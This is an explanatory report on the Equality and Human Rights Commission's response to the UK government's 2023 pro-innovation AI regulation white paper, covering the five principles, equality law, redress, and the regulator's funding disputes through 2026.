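# The Equality and Human Rights Commission's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper

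## The white paper's plan and the EHRC's place in it

In June 2023 the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the publicly funded body that enforces equality law in Great Britain, responded to the UK government's plan for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). It welcomed the plan as a step forward, but warned in a press release, *AI safeguards ‘inadequate’, watchdog warns* (2023), that the proposals gave too little weight to equality and human rights and that it could not do its part without more money. The warning mattered because the government planned to rely on existing bodies, including the EHRC, to regulate AI, rather than propose a new AI law or regulator.

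The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the plan on 29 March 2023 as a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A white paper is a policy document whose proposals have no legal force. The plan followed a July 2022 policy paper, on which more than 130 organisations and individuals had commented. The consultation on the white paper ran until 21 June and received 409 responses, according to the government's consultation page, *AI regulation* (2023).

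### The regulator-led model

DSIT started from a complaint that businesses had made to it. No single law governs AI in the UK. A firm that uses it may fall under data protection law, equality law, consumer law and the rules of its own industry all at once, often with a different regulator for each. To illustrate the problem, the UK government invented an insurer that wants to set premiums by algorithm and has delayed the product because it cannot work out how to comply. The proposed remedy was to keep the existing regulators and give them five common principles, which each would apply within its own field:

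- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and securely, and those responsible should keep checking for risks throughout a system's life.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- **Fairness:** AI systems should respect legal rights and should not discriminate unfairly.
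- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress:** where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

Fairness is the principle closest to the EHRC's work. Under the white paper's definition, an AI system should respect the legal rights of people and organisations, should not "discriminate unfairly" against anyone and should not make markets unfair. There is no single test, because those who build and use AI should also consider which definition of fairness suits the system's use, its outcomes and the relevant law. DSIT expected each regulator to describe fairness for its own field, taking account of equality, human rights, data protection and consumer law. An annex left regulators to decide where fairness is relevant, "which it may not always be". The government's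 announcement of the same day, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation in first artificial intelligence* (2023), was blunter. It omitted the word "unfairly" and said that AI has to comply with existing law and "must not discriminate against individuals".

DSIT did not name human rights in the principles, though it mentioned them in its explanation of fairness. Some respondents in 2022 had asked for an explicit reference. DSIT replied that it expected regulators to follow existing law anyway. It also said the plan would create no new rights or routes to redress at this stage.

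At first, the principles would have no statutory force. Regulators would apply them at their own discretion, using "the powers and resources available to them". The UK government expected to legislate later, "when parliamentary time allows", for a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. The duty would only have required a regulator to show that it had taken the principles into account, and the regulator could still conclude that one of them called for no action in its field. DSIT reserved the right never to introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked. Some regulators had already told the department that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles, which was a reason to doubt that the voluntary stage would work for every regulator.

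The regulators' main task was to write guidance. According to the UK government's press release, they would issue it "over the next 12 months", but the white paper's timetable was looser. In the first six months, ministers would send regulators the principles with some initial advice on applying them. In the next six, ministers would "encourage key regulators to publish guidance". After a year, they would turn to the regulators that had not done so.

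A central function inside government would coordinate the scheme. Its staff would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, find gaps and conflicts between regulators, and evaluate whether the framework was working. They would also support a "sandbox", in which regulators help firms bring new AI products to market. DSIT thought an independent body might take over these tasks in the longer term, but ruled out a new AI regulator.

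### The government's case

The UK government based this design on the claim that the risk of an AI system depends mostly on its use. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop may use the same technology as one that helps with medical diagnosis, but it would be odd to regulate them the same way. Even within critical infrastructure, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless. The government therefore declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It also wanted regulators to consider the risks of not using AI, since refusing a useful tool in healthcare or heavy industry can also do harm.

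If the risk of AI depends on its use, the regulators who already oversee that use are best placed to judge it. The medicines regulator, for instance, had published a roadmap on AI in medical devices in 2022 without waiting for an AI law. DSIT thought a new cross-sector regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with such work. The academic paper *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* gave this part of the argument some support. It credited the sector-led approach with several novel initiatives that suited their contexts, but objected to central government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation by weakening checks.

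DSIT also argued that it was too early to legislate for AI. It defined AI loosely, by its "adaptivity" (it learns patterns from data that people often cannot easily discern) and its "autonomy" (it can make decisions without a human's ongoing control), because a rigid legal definition might soon be out of date. ChatGPT was four months old, researchers did not agree on how such models worked or what they could do, and DSIT called specific regulation of them premature. It cited a review in which Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, warned that a rush to regulate would stifle innovation. Compliance also costs small firms proportionately more, and the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. If a gap appeared, Parliament could fill it with a targeted law, as in DSIT's example of self-driving vehicles, which plainly do not fit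 a system that licenses human drivers.

Ministers saw protection and growth as compatible. They reasoned that people who distrust AI will not use it, so a regulator that deals with discrimination also helps the industry.

The case for this plan seems reasonable, but it assumes that regulators have the people and skills to carry it out. The UK government reported that many of them may have gaps in AI expertise and organisational capacity, and suggested a shared pool of experts as one solution. techUK, a technology trade body, welcomed the plan but said in the government's press release that ministers "must now prioritise building the necessary regulatory capacity".

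### What the EHRC is and what it can do

The EHRC fits the model awkwardly because it does not regulate a particular sector. According to Access to Law's *Equality and Human Rights Commission*, it opened on 1 October 2007 and replaced three older commissions, on sex, race and disability. It also took on age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and human rights. It now covers every employer, service provider and public body in England, Scotland and Wales. The United Nations recognises it as an "A status" national human rights institution, and it advises government and Parliament.

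Both of DSIT's main examples on fairness included a role for the EHRC. It would write joint guidance on insurance with the data protection and financial regulators, and on recruitment with the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies. But the UK government did not plan to extend any regulator's remit, so the EHRC would have to rely on existing laws for this work.

The main equality law is the Equality Act 2010, which bars employers, service providers and public bodies from discriminating on the basis of nine protected characteristics. Citizens Advice's *What's the public sector equality duty?* lists these as race, sex, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination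 means applying a rule to everyone that puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

Suppose an employer uses AI to shortlist applicants from their application forms. If the system scores a woman lower because she is a woman, that is direct discrimination. If it marks down anyone with a gap in their employment, it applies the same rule to everyone but will probably disadvantage more women than men, since more women take time out to care for children. The employer would then have to justify the rule, even if nobody intended the effect or knew that the system had learned the pattern from past hiring decisions.

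The Human Rights Act 1998 protects rights from the European Convention on Human Rights that equality law does not cover, such as privacy and a fair trial. But it binds only public bodies and private bodies carrying out public functions. A police force that scans faces in the street has to respect people's right to private life under the Act, while a supermarket that scans its customers has no such duty, although equality and data protection law still apply.

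Public bodies are also subject to the Public Sector Equality Duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. In their work they must pay "due regard" to ending discrimination, making opportunities more equal and improving relations between groups. The duty governs how they reach decisions. A council that buys software to detect benefit fraud must properly consider the effect on, say, disabled claimants, but it may still go ahead. Even if the council breaches the duty, its decision may still stand, according to the housing charity Shelter's *Public sector equality duty under the Equality Act 2010*. Regulators are public bodies too, so they owe the same duty when they write guidance on AI. The duty that DSIT put off, to have due regard to the five principles, would have taken the same form.

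The EHRC prefers to start enforcement with advice and to use its formal powers if that fails. As it describes those powers, it can hold an inquiry into a whole sector without suspecting anyone of a breach, and can require organisations to supply information. To investigate a particular organisation, it must first suspect an unlawful act. If it finds one, it can serve an unlawful act notice, which may require the organisation to prepare an action plan, or it can make a formal agreement in which the organisation admits nothing. It can also ask a court to stop discrimination that it thinks is likely to happen. Bodies it has investigated include the Labour Party, over antisemitism, and the BBC, over equal pay.

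The Equality Act 2006, which sets out these powers, allows the EHRC to act against discrimination even if it does not know of anyone who has suffered from it. This seems particularly useful for AI, because a rejected applicant who never learns that software sifted the applications is unlikely to complain.

The EHRC has a separate enforcement route for public bodies. It can assess how well a body has met the equality duty, even if it does not suspect a breach, and can then serve a compliance notice and ask a court to enforce it. Where the general duty is at issue, it must carry out the assessment first, so this route is unlikely to be quick.

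The EHRC has weaker powers over human rights than over equality. It can use investigations and unlawful act notices only to enforce equality law. Under the Equality Act 2006 it can help individuals with discrimination cases, but it normally has to stop if the discrimination claim ends and only a human rights claim remains. It can hold inquiries into human rights matters. It can also seek judicial review, a court challenge to a public body's conduct, in its own name if the conduct has or would have a victim. It cannot impose fines itself and must rely on a court to do so.

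### The EHRC's work on AI before June 2023

The EHRC was working on AI before the white paper appeared. In *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (2022), it called AI a major strand of its new three-year strategy and announced guidance for public bodies. It published the guidance, *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022), on 1 September. The guidance advised staff who buy, build, use or oversee AI to consider the equality duty, be open about how the technology is used and keep systems under review.

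The EHRC explained that bias may already be in the data, come from the people who train the system, or build up as the system runs. Its example is a police force that arrests younger people and Black people more than others. The force releases most of them without charge but keeps their pictures and uses these to train facial recognition software that helps decide where officers go. The software then influences whom the force arrests and may reinforce the original bias. The force notices this, suspends the system and considers retraining it on better data. The guide did not deal with the Human Rights Act or data protection law, so it covered only the equality side of the EHRC's remit.

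The EHRC planned to work with around 30 local authorities from October 2022 to learn how they used AI in essential services such as benefits, amid concern that automated systems were wrongly flagging certain families as fraud risks. By June 2023 it had found that some councils were using AI to identify benefit fraud and to calculate risks such as homelessness. It found some good practice in how they considered equality, but also cases where they could do more. Councils often could not see how the systems worked, which limited their ability to meet their duty to consider the effect on equality.

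Outside the public sector, the EHRC was supporting a taxi driver's race discrimination claim over Uber's use of facial recognition to check identity. It was also looking into AI in recruitment. Between 20 and 25 of its staff spent part of their time on AI, according to a minister's answer of 16 June 2023 in Parallel Parliament's *Government Equalities Office* (2023).

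## What the EHRC told the government in June 2023

The EHRC published its full response on 27 June 2023, six days after the consultation closed. It was 23 pages long, according to Carter's *EHRC*, an article for the technology news site DIGIT. The full text no longer comes up in searches. The best guides to it are the press release; Computer Weekly's *UK AI plans offer ‘inadequate’ human rights protection, says EHRC*, which quotes several passages; and Whittaker's *Regulating AI*, a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon.

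The EHRC's press release was harsher than its response. In the response, the EHRC was broadly supportive and urged the government to "better integrate" human rights and equality into its plan. The press release's headline called the safeguards "inadequate", and the EHRC's chair, Baroness Kishwer Falkner, said that "the proposed regulations do not go far enough", although DSIT had proposed no regulations, only principles for regulators to apply at their discretion.

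### What the EHRC accepted

The EHRC supported a framework based on principles and singled out fairness as the one that underpins its own work. It also agreed that, because the technology keeps changing, regulators should identify AI by its characteristics rather than by a fixed definition. The EHRC gave up little by agreeing, because equality law applies however AI is defined. An employer that discriminates breaks the Equality Act whether it used a manager's judgement, a spreadsheet or a neural network to choose candidates.

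The EHRC also did not dispute the choice of existing regulators. Carter reported that it thought they were perhaps the best placed to deal with AI, provided they had the money, because they know their subjects and already have links with industry.

According to Whittaker, the EHRC welcomed the non-statutory start but remained open to legislation if it proved necessary. If Parliament did eventually require regulators to have due regard to the five principles, the EHRC wanted ministers to consider how this would fit with the Human Rights Act and the Equality Act. The caution makes sense because regulators must already have due regard to equality and must also act compatibly with people's Convention rights, which is a stricter obligation. If Parliament added a new duty without explaining how it related to these two, a regulator might start to treat a binding right as one consideration among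 several.

The EHRC's relaxed view of a voluntary scheme is a little surprising. It had just found that some councils could do more to consider equality when they used AI, even though they have a statutory duty to do so. Regulators with no duty to apply the principles would presumably be even less reliable in applying them.

Others favoured stronger regulation that month. Richard Lochhead, a Scottish Government minister, said that "hands-off, non-statutory regulation of AI will not meet Scotland's needs". Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, wanted a statutory footing and a specialist regulator. The EHRC asked for neither, so its criticisms are best read as suggested changes to the government's model.

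### The wording of the principles

Most of these amendments concerned what the white paper said about rights. The EHRC complained that DSIT had mentioned human rights explicitly only under fairness, as one consideration among others and in connection with discrimination. Elsewhere DSIT had only alluded to them, by noting that regulators are subject to the Human Rights Act. The EHRC approved of the link between fairness and human rights, but objected that DSIT had not linked human rights to any of the other four principles. It wrote that fairness "does not cover the full and broad range of human rights", or all the risks of AI, some of which would become apparent only over time.

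The civil liberties group Liberty (2023) also noted that the phrase "human rights" appeared "a mere handful" of times in the document.

The placement of the reference to human rights mattered because regulators were supposed to turn the principles into guidance, and DSIT had let each regulator decide where fairness was relevant. A regulator that decided fairness was not relevant would therefore set aside the only principle that mentioned human rights. Regulators writing guidance on the other principles would find no mention of the right to life under safety or the right to a fair hearing under redress.

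Some respondents had made a similar complaint in 2022, and DSIT had replied in the white paper that it expected regulators to follow existing law anyway. That reply was accurate but incomplete, because the Human Rights Act binds regulators but not most of the companies they oversee. If the principles had named human rights throughout, regulators could have used their guidance to ask those companies to respect them too. This would not have created new rights, and no court could have enforced the request, so the gain would have been modest, but the EHRC still seems to have the stronger argument.

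The EHRC's main example of a neglected right was privacy. It said DSIT had not sufficiently acknowledged that privacy is broader than data security or data protection. It also pointed out that AI creates new possibilities, such as constant surveillance by facial recognition. Data protection law governs how organisations collect, keep and use information about people. The right to private life also covers people's freedom to go about without being watched.

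Police cameras in a town centre could compare every face with a list of suspects and, within seconds, delete those that don't match. The police might store almost nothing and lose none of it to hackers, but they would still have checked everyone who walked past. Data protection law requires a good reason for using people's faces to identify them, so the gap in the law may be narrower than this example suggests. The EHRC's complaint, though, was about a policy document, and a regulator that took its idea of privacy from that document might well have concluded that secure storage was enough.

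The EHRC said that the white paper made "only limited reference" to equality. This seems fair, if slightly ungenerous. DSIT did tell regulators to take account of equality law when they described fairness, and it gave the EHRC a role in its examples on insurance and recruitment.

The EHRC's more specific complaint was that DSIT had left out regulators' own obligations under the Public Sector Equality Duty, "despite the widely acknowledged risk of discrimination from AI systems". The omission did not change those obligations. When the medicines regulator writes guidance on software that diagnoses skin cancer, for example, it should already consider whether the software works as well on dark skin as on light. But DSIT could have fixed the omission with a sentence, and this would have been useful because the EHRC's research on councils suggests that public bodies do not always give the duty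 proper attention when AI is involved.

The EHRC asked the government to rework the proposals to reflect two international texts that put more emphasis on human rights. These were the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The UK belongs to both organisations and had endorsed both texts, neither of which is legally binding. The EHRC was therefore asking ministers to bring domestic policy into line with what the UK had already agreed to internationally.

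The EHRC also wanted organisations to meet the OECD's standard of "meaningful" transparency when they explained how and why they used AI. Whittaker described this as a higher threshold than DSIT's standard of "appropriate" transparency. The government had asked in its consultation whether it would be enough to require organisations "to make it clear when they are using AI".

A recruitment case shows why telling applicants that a company uses AI might not be enough. In Pinsent Masons' *Kate Dodd tells HRNews about HR’s role in understanding AI technology*, Dodd, a diversity consultant, described a client that had promised an interview to any disabled applicant who met the minimum criteria for a job. The client had not realised that its AI screening software took no account of the promise, and people who should have had interviews did not get them. An accurate notice that the company used AI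 would not have helped these applicants. They, and perhaps the company, needed to know what the software looked for.

"Appropriate" and "meaningful" overlap, since the OECD also allows the amount of information to vary with the context. But "meaningful" sets a minimum, because the information has to be of some use to the person who receives it. An organisation could more easily judge very little transparency to be "appropriate" than "meaningful".

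### Redress

The EHRC also objected that the existing routes to redress were inadequate, which DSIT could not have fixed by redrafting the principles. The white paper made contestability and redress one of its five principles but offered no new way to obtain redress, and the UK government asked in the consultation whether the current routes were adequate. According to Computer Weekly, the EHRC described them as a patchwork of sector-specific mechanisms and said it was vital for the government to create adequate routes so that people could effectively challenge harms from AI.

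What victims of biased software can do about it depends on who was using the software. Suppose a bank, an employer and a shop all use software with the same racial bias. If the bank refuses a customer a loan, the customer can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the financial ombudsman. A job applicant has to bring a claim in an employment tribunal, and a shopper has to sue in a county court.

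This follows fairly directly from the regulator-led model. DSIT wanted to work through existing regulators without extending their remits, which meant keeping the existing arrangements for complaints. A central function could look for gaps, but it could not give anyone a right to complain. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came to much the same view of the law as a whole in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), calling it "patchy and confused".

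The EHRC also raised practical obstacles to challenging discrimination by AI, such as access to legal aid, the public funding for people who cannot afford a lawyer. These obstacles could matter more in AI cases than in others. A woman whose manager tells her that he does not promote mothers already has evidence. If a scoring system marks her down instead, she may not know that there is anything to look for, and she may need a lawyer to obtain the records and an expert to interpret them.

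DSIT could reasonably have replied that access to legal aid is a problem for discrimination claims in general, and that a policy paper on AI was an odd place to solve it. That reply would not have answered the criticism of the patchwork of existing routes to redress, since DSIT had chosen to rely on them and had itself asked whether they were good enough. A weakness in the EHRC's position is that, in the accounts by Computer Weekly and Whittaker, it called for adequate routes but did not propose a particular one, such as an ombudsman for AI.

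### The request for money

The white paper gave named regulators new responsibilities, including an expectation that they would publish guidance within 12 months. The EHRC said this work was unfunded because it fell outside the commitments in its current business plan, Computer Weekly reported. It called on the government to help regulators build capacity, and warned that the new regime would fail if they were not appropriately funded.

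The business plan bears this out. EHRC's *Addressing the equality and human rights impact of digital services* lists what it intended to do from April 2023 to March 2024. On AI, it planned to:

- research the use of AI in recruitment and take legal action where appropriate;
- analyse the risks of police facial recognition;
- work with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, on a tool to test for algorithmic bias;
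- agree joint standards with other regulators;
- follow up its research on councils.

It also planned to influence the white paper. Guidance on the five principles is not on the list.

But "outside our business plan" doesn't mean "impossible". The EHRC writes the plan and can change it, though it would have to drop something else. It clearly knew the white paper was coming, since it planned to influence it, but it may not have known about the 12-month deadline. The deadline was also less strict than the EHRC implied, since under the white paper's timetable ministers would only encourage regulators to publish.

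The EHRC had also done some of the work already. It had published guidance for public bodies in 2022, and thought private and voluntary organisations could apply the same principles.

The EHRC staff who worked on AI spent only part of their time on it. Having them write guidance would presumably have left less time for the recruitment research or the police work, which deal with actual uses of AI.

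Falkner put the case more strongly in the press release. She said the EHRC needed to "boost our capability and scale up our operation" but "cannot do that without government funding". Without more money and a greater focus on rights, she said, "the equality risks associated with AI will continue unchecked". That last claim goes too far, because the EHRC was already providing some check, even if not enough, by supporting the driver's case against Uber and examining how councils used AI.

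Falkner also argued that innovation depends on regulation. She said people want the benefits of new technology but also need "safety nets". Ministers had made a similar point about public trust, and she used it to argue for a larger regulator.

Senior figures in the AI industry had recently warned that the technology might threaten humanity's survival, and the EHRC cited such warnings in its response. In the notes to its press release, it also cited Margrethe Vestager, the European Commissioner for Competition, who had said that discrimination was a more pressing concern than extinction. She gave the example of AI being used to decide on mortgage applications, an issue much closer to the EHRC's work.

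Besides money to write its own guidance, the EHRC wanted the government to recognise and fund a larger role for it, helping regulators in every sector meet their obligations under the Public Sector Equality Duty and the Human Rights Act. Whittaker described this request after the EHRC's 2024 update without clearly dating it, but the mention of the 12-month timetable suggests it comes from the 2023 response.

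The idea fits the regulator-led model rather well. The EHRC cannot know every industry as well as its regulator does, but it can supply expertise in discrimination law to financial or medical regulators, which may have no specialists of their own. One team of equality specialists would probably cost less than having each regulator hire its own. The EHRC could also build on its existing memorandum of understanding with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. However, other regulators might come to see equality as the EHRC's job, even though they have the duty themselves.

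The EHRC stood to gain from almost everything it proposed. It would have had more money and a larger role, and principles with more about equality and human rights would have made its expertise more important to other regulators. This is a reason for caution about its statement that it was "uniquely placed" to soften the harms of new technology. But it also asked for funds for other regulators, including the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the ICO and the competition, communications and financial regulators work together.

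DSIT itself had conceded that many regulators might lack expertise and capacity. Legal academics at the University of Bristol, who were not seeking money for a regulator, also found no way to close the gap in capability, according to Sanchez-Graells's summary of their submission in *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper*.

The other regulators' responses offer less clear support. According to Carter, the ICO's reply to the white paper was mostly about who would issue guidance, and the Competition and Markets Authority saw benefits in the government's approach. Neither seems to have made a lack of money its main complaint. The EHRC may have been unusually short of money, or unusually keen to ask for it.

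In its press release, the EHRC called for "significantly more funding" but named no sum for either the guidance or the larger role. This made the request harder to judge, and ministers could accept the argument and still decide that a small amount was enough.

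## Money and staff: the government's reply and what followed

The government took more than seven months to answer the EHRC's request for money, and in the meantime the EHRC repeated the request in Parliament. On 21 November 2023 Anna Boaden, its director of policy and human rights, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry *Large language models* (2023). She said that the EHRC's budget had not risen in ten years, a cut of about 30% after inflation.

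According to Boaden, this made it hard to bring in technical experts and limited the EHRC's ability to go to court. She expected the cost of AI cases to "far exceed" what the EHRC could afford. The second problem seems worse, because the EHRC's influence over a company rests partly on the threat of a lawsuit, and a company that knows the EHRC can't pay for a long case has less reason to settle.

Officials from three better-resourced regulators gave evidence alongside her. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom, the communications regulator, thought it was "in a pretty good place". It had hired data scientists and engineers to prepare for new online safety laws, and could set its own salaries. The Competition and Markets Authority already had a specialist data unit. Stephen Almond of the ICO said it could do more with more money, but could achieve good results with what it had. This suggests that the EHRC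 really was shorter of money than its peers.

Boaden also called AI "a new area of work" for the EHRC and "a small part of what we do". This was candid, but hard to reconcile with the EHRC's claim in 2022 that AI was a major strand of its strategy. A minister could fairly have asked why the EHRC had not moved more of its existing budget to AI.

### The £10 million

In its February 2024 reply to the consultation, the UK government announced £10 million to "jumpstart regulators' AI capabilities". This was part of a package of more than £100 million, most of which went to AI research.

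Most respondents liked the white paper's idea of a shared pool of AI experts, but the government dropped it because regulators said they needed tools and skills suited to their own fields. The government intended the new fund particularly for "regulators with less mature AI expertise", a description that fitted the EHRC.

The government had accepted that regulators needed help, but the fund was for research and practical tools, which was not the kind of help the EHRC most wanted. It might have paid for software to test a recruitment system for bias but, as the government described it, not for lawyers to bring a case against the employer using that system. It was also not obviously meant to pay for staff to write guidance, the work the EHRC had called unfunded.

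The sum was also modest. The government asked thirteen regulators, including the EHRC, for their AI plans. Split equally among them, the £10 million would have given each about £0.77 million. In an undated answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, a minister expected to allocate the money over 2024–25 and 2025–26. An equal share would have been about £385,000 a year, or just over 2% of the EHRC's £17.1 million budget. The government never proposed an equal split, so the EHRC could have received more, or nothing.

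The 13 regulators had until 30 April 2024 to publish their plans. The government asked them to describe the AI risks in their fields, their work on the five principles, what they would do over the next 12 months, and how their current capability compared with what they needed. The EHRC used this opportunity to explain its shortage of money publicly.

### The April 2024 update

The EHRC published its plan on the day of the deadline. Smulian, in *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*, quotes it as saying that the government had "not provided any additional resources" so far. The EHRC said it would use the five principles in its planned enforcement work and in its advice to governments and parliaments. Anything more would require "a significant reallocation of our resources", which it said was impossible within its existing budget and strategic commitments.

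The EHRC therefore had no plans to write dedicated guidance on the principles before its strategic plan ended in March 2025. This was partly a choice, since the EHRC sets its own commitments.

The EHRC had four AI priorities for 2024–25, listed in Freeths' *EHRC and ICO plans for 2024/25*:

- digital exclusion, particularly of older and disabled people who need local services;
- the use of AI in recruitment;
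- ways to address bias and discrimination in AI systems;
- police use of facial recognition.

These deal with things already happening to people, while guidance on the principles would have explained a policy with no legal force. If the EHRC could afford only one, it probably chose correctly. The choice was still a problem for the government, because its model depended on regulators writing the guidance.

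The EHRC also compared AI with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. After Horizon showed losses that had never happened, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches. The EHRC said current AI systems were "many times more powerful and complex" than Horizon, and that strong, properly funded regulation was essential to prevent a repeat.

The comparison with the Post Office Horizon scandal is a good warning about institutions that trust computer records over the people accused on the basis of them, but a weaker argument for giving the EHRC more money. Horizon was not AI, and the central failure was not one of equality law. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, and the courts presumed that its computers worked. A better-funded equality regulator would probably not have stopped the scandal.

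### Work within the existing budget

The EHRC continued to write about AI, and in 2024 it issued new guidance for public bodies. UKAuthority's *AI focused update for equality guidance* described the guidance as help with adopting AI without putting equality at risk. John Kirkpatrick, the EHRC's chief executive, said that AI "can perpetuate bias and discrimination when it's implemented poorly", and urged public bodies to consider both the benefits and the harms for people with protected characteristics. The EHRC also produced case studies of local authorities' use of AI.

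So the EHRC could find staff to write guidance on AI when it concerned a law it already enforced. Its refusal to write about the five principles therefore looks more like a choice about priorities than a complete lack of capacity, though a larger budget would have made the choice easier.

In April 2025 the EHRC worked with the Local Government Association, which represents councils, on how to source AI, according to *News from the Equality and Human Rights Commission* (2025). This was a sensible use of a small team, because a council's power to demand an explanation of how a system works is greatest before it signs the contract.

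The EHRC also supported the Fairness Innovation Challenge, as did the ICO. DSIT launched the challenge in 2023 with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, to fund new ways to deal with bias and discrimination in AI systems. DSIT (2025) put the funding at more than £465,000. The grants were for the projects, so they added little to the EHRC's own budget.

AI then became less prominent in the EHRC's plans. Its 2022–23 business plan had listed digital services and AI as one of six main headings (EHRC, 2022). For 2025–28 the EHRC grouped its work differently and put the risks of AI under "participation and good relations". Local Government Lawyer reported that this area also covered the effect of digital public services on older and disabled people, school exclusions and freedom of expression.

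The EHRC's *Strategic plan 2025 to 2028* no longer has a heading for AI, which does not help the regulator's case for more AI funding. The change may not mean much less work on AI, since recruitment software could also come under the plan's separate heading on work. The plan still lists AI among the "significant new opportunities and threats".

### Where the money went

No full breakdown of the £10 million came up in searches. The minister had expected to launch the fund in the summer of 2024, but the Conservatives lost power in that July's general election. The closest match under the Labour government is the AI Capability Fund. It is run by the Regulatory Innovation Office, which Labour created in October 2024 to remove regulatory obstacles to new technology.

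In a report on its first year, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) put the fund at up to £3.6 million but did not say whether this came from the £10 million. If the fund was part of the £10 million, the government had committed little more than a third of that money 20 months after announcing it.

The recipients included the aviation regulator, which would use AI to analyse accident reports, and the energy regulator, which wanted a tool to speed up funding for infrastructure. The nuclear regulator would run a sandbox for AI in nuclear installations. The DRCF (2025), the forum for the four main digital regulators, received £800,000 for an online library of digital rules, and the ICO received separate funding. The EHRC was not a named recipient, and there is no sign that it received any of the £10 million in another way.

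The government's purpose in funding regulators also seems to have changed. In February 2024 it wanted them to build "their everyday ability to address AI risks". By September 2025, the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* presented £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability as a way to streamline regulation and bring new technology to market faster. The EHRC does not license aircraft or approve power lines, so it has few decisions of that sort to speed up, and it may never have applied for the money.

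On 28 January 2026 ministers published another request for regulators' AI plans. The joint letter from the technology and business departments, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (DSIT and DBT, 2026), went to 19 regulators in sectors where the government thought AI had the most potential. Each regulator had to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on it every year.

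Neither the EHRC nor Ofcom was on the list, so the government was hardly singling out the equality regulator. But in 2024 it had at least asked the EHRC what it needed, and two years later it left the EHRC out of the exercise.

### The frozen budget

A week after that letter, on 4 February 2026, the EHRC's new chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that capacity and resources were among the EHRC's biggest problems in regulating AI. Its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. It had since taken on extra work, such as enforcing gender pay gap reporting rules. She expected a small cost-of-living increase in 2026–27, but gave no figure.

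Stephenson described the freeze as "a 35% cut over the last 10 years", but it dates from 2012, about 14 years earlier. A fixed budget loses 35% of its value when prices rise by about 54%. Over 14 years, that is an average of roughly 3% a year, only a little above Britain's actual rate of consumer price inflation. Over ten years, it is more than 4% a year, which is too high. The 35% is therefore best read as a slight overestimate of the loss since 2012. It is broadly consistent with Boaden's figure of 30% in 2023.

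By Stephenson's figure, the EHRC would need about £26.3 million a year to buy what £17.1 million once bought. That annual gap of £9.2 million is almost as large as the whole fund the government had announced for all regulators, which was a one-off sum to be spread over two years. Even an equal share of the fund would have temporarily closed only a small part of the gap.

Ofcom's Andrew Breeze told the same hearing that the regulator had around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. In June 2023 the EHRC had 20 to 25 staff who spent part of their time on AI, and they were not necessarily technical specialists. If an expert costs £80,000 a year in pay and overheads, a team the size of Ofcom's would cost £4.8 million a year, more than a quarter of the EHRC's budget.

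The EHRC needs fewer than 60 such experts. Ofcom has to oversee an estimated 150,000 online services, as well as broadcasting, telecoms and post, and fees from the companies it regulates cover most of its costs. The EHRC depends on a government grant, and its remit is so broad that a similar fee would be hard to design. It still needs some staff who can examine an algorithm. Stephenson said it had strong powers to obtain evidence and could "interrogate the data" behind a system that seemed to discriminate, but those powers are of limited use without staff who understand the evidence.

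With more money, she wanted to give other regulators more help in understanding equality and human rights, much as the EHRC had proposed in 2023. She also wanted to examine fields with less oversight, such as criminal justice and social security. Her example was a system that the tax authority, HMRC, had used to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, the claimants had not left permanently. Some might have returned by crossing the land border from the Republic of Ireland into Northern Ireland, which the data did not show.

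The EHRC itself used AI to save money. After a court ruling on the Equality Act, it consulted on its code of practice and received more than 50,000 responses, compared with about 500 for an earlier draft. It used AI to group the responses by theme, and staff then reviewed them. Stephenson said that without AI the work would have taken several years or cost several hundred thousand pounds. The episode also shows how a controversy unrelated to AI can take up a small regulator's time.

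The government had a reasonable case for not simply paying what the EHRC wanted. Public money was limited, and almost any regulator could use more of it. William Malcolm of the ICO made this point at the hearing when he said the ICO's job was to work within its budget and put its resources where they had the most effect. The government could also get more from shared guidance and tools than from building a separate AI team in every regulator. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the extensive collaboration between regulators, including through the DRCF. The EHRC is also independent, so it could have given AI a larger share of its £17.1 million.

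Working with other regulators had helped the EHRC to some extent. The ICO had consulted it about guidance on fairness, and Boaden had told the Lords that the EHRC's exclusion from the DRCF was not a particular problem. But an online library for businesses would not help the EHRC test an algorithm or pay for a court case.

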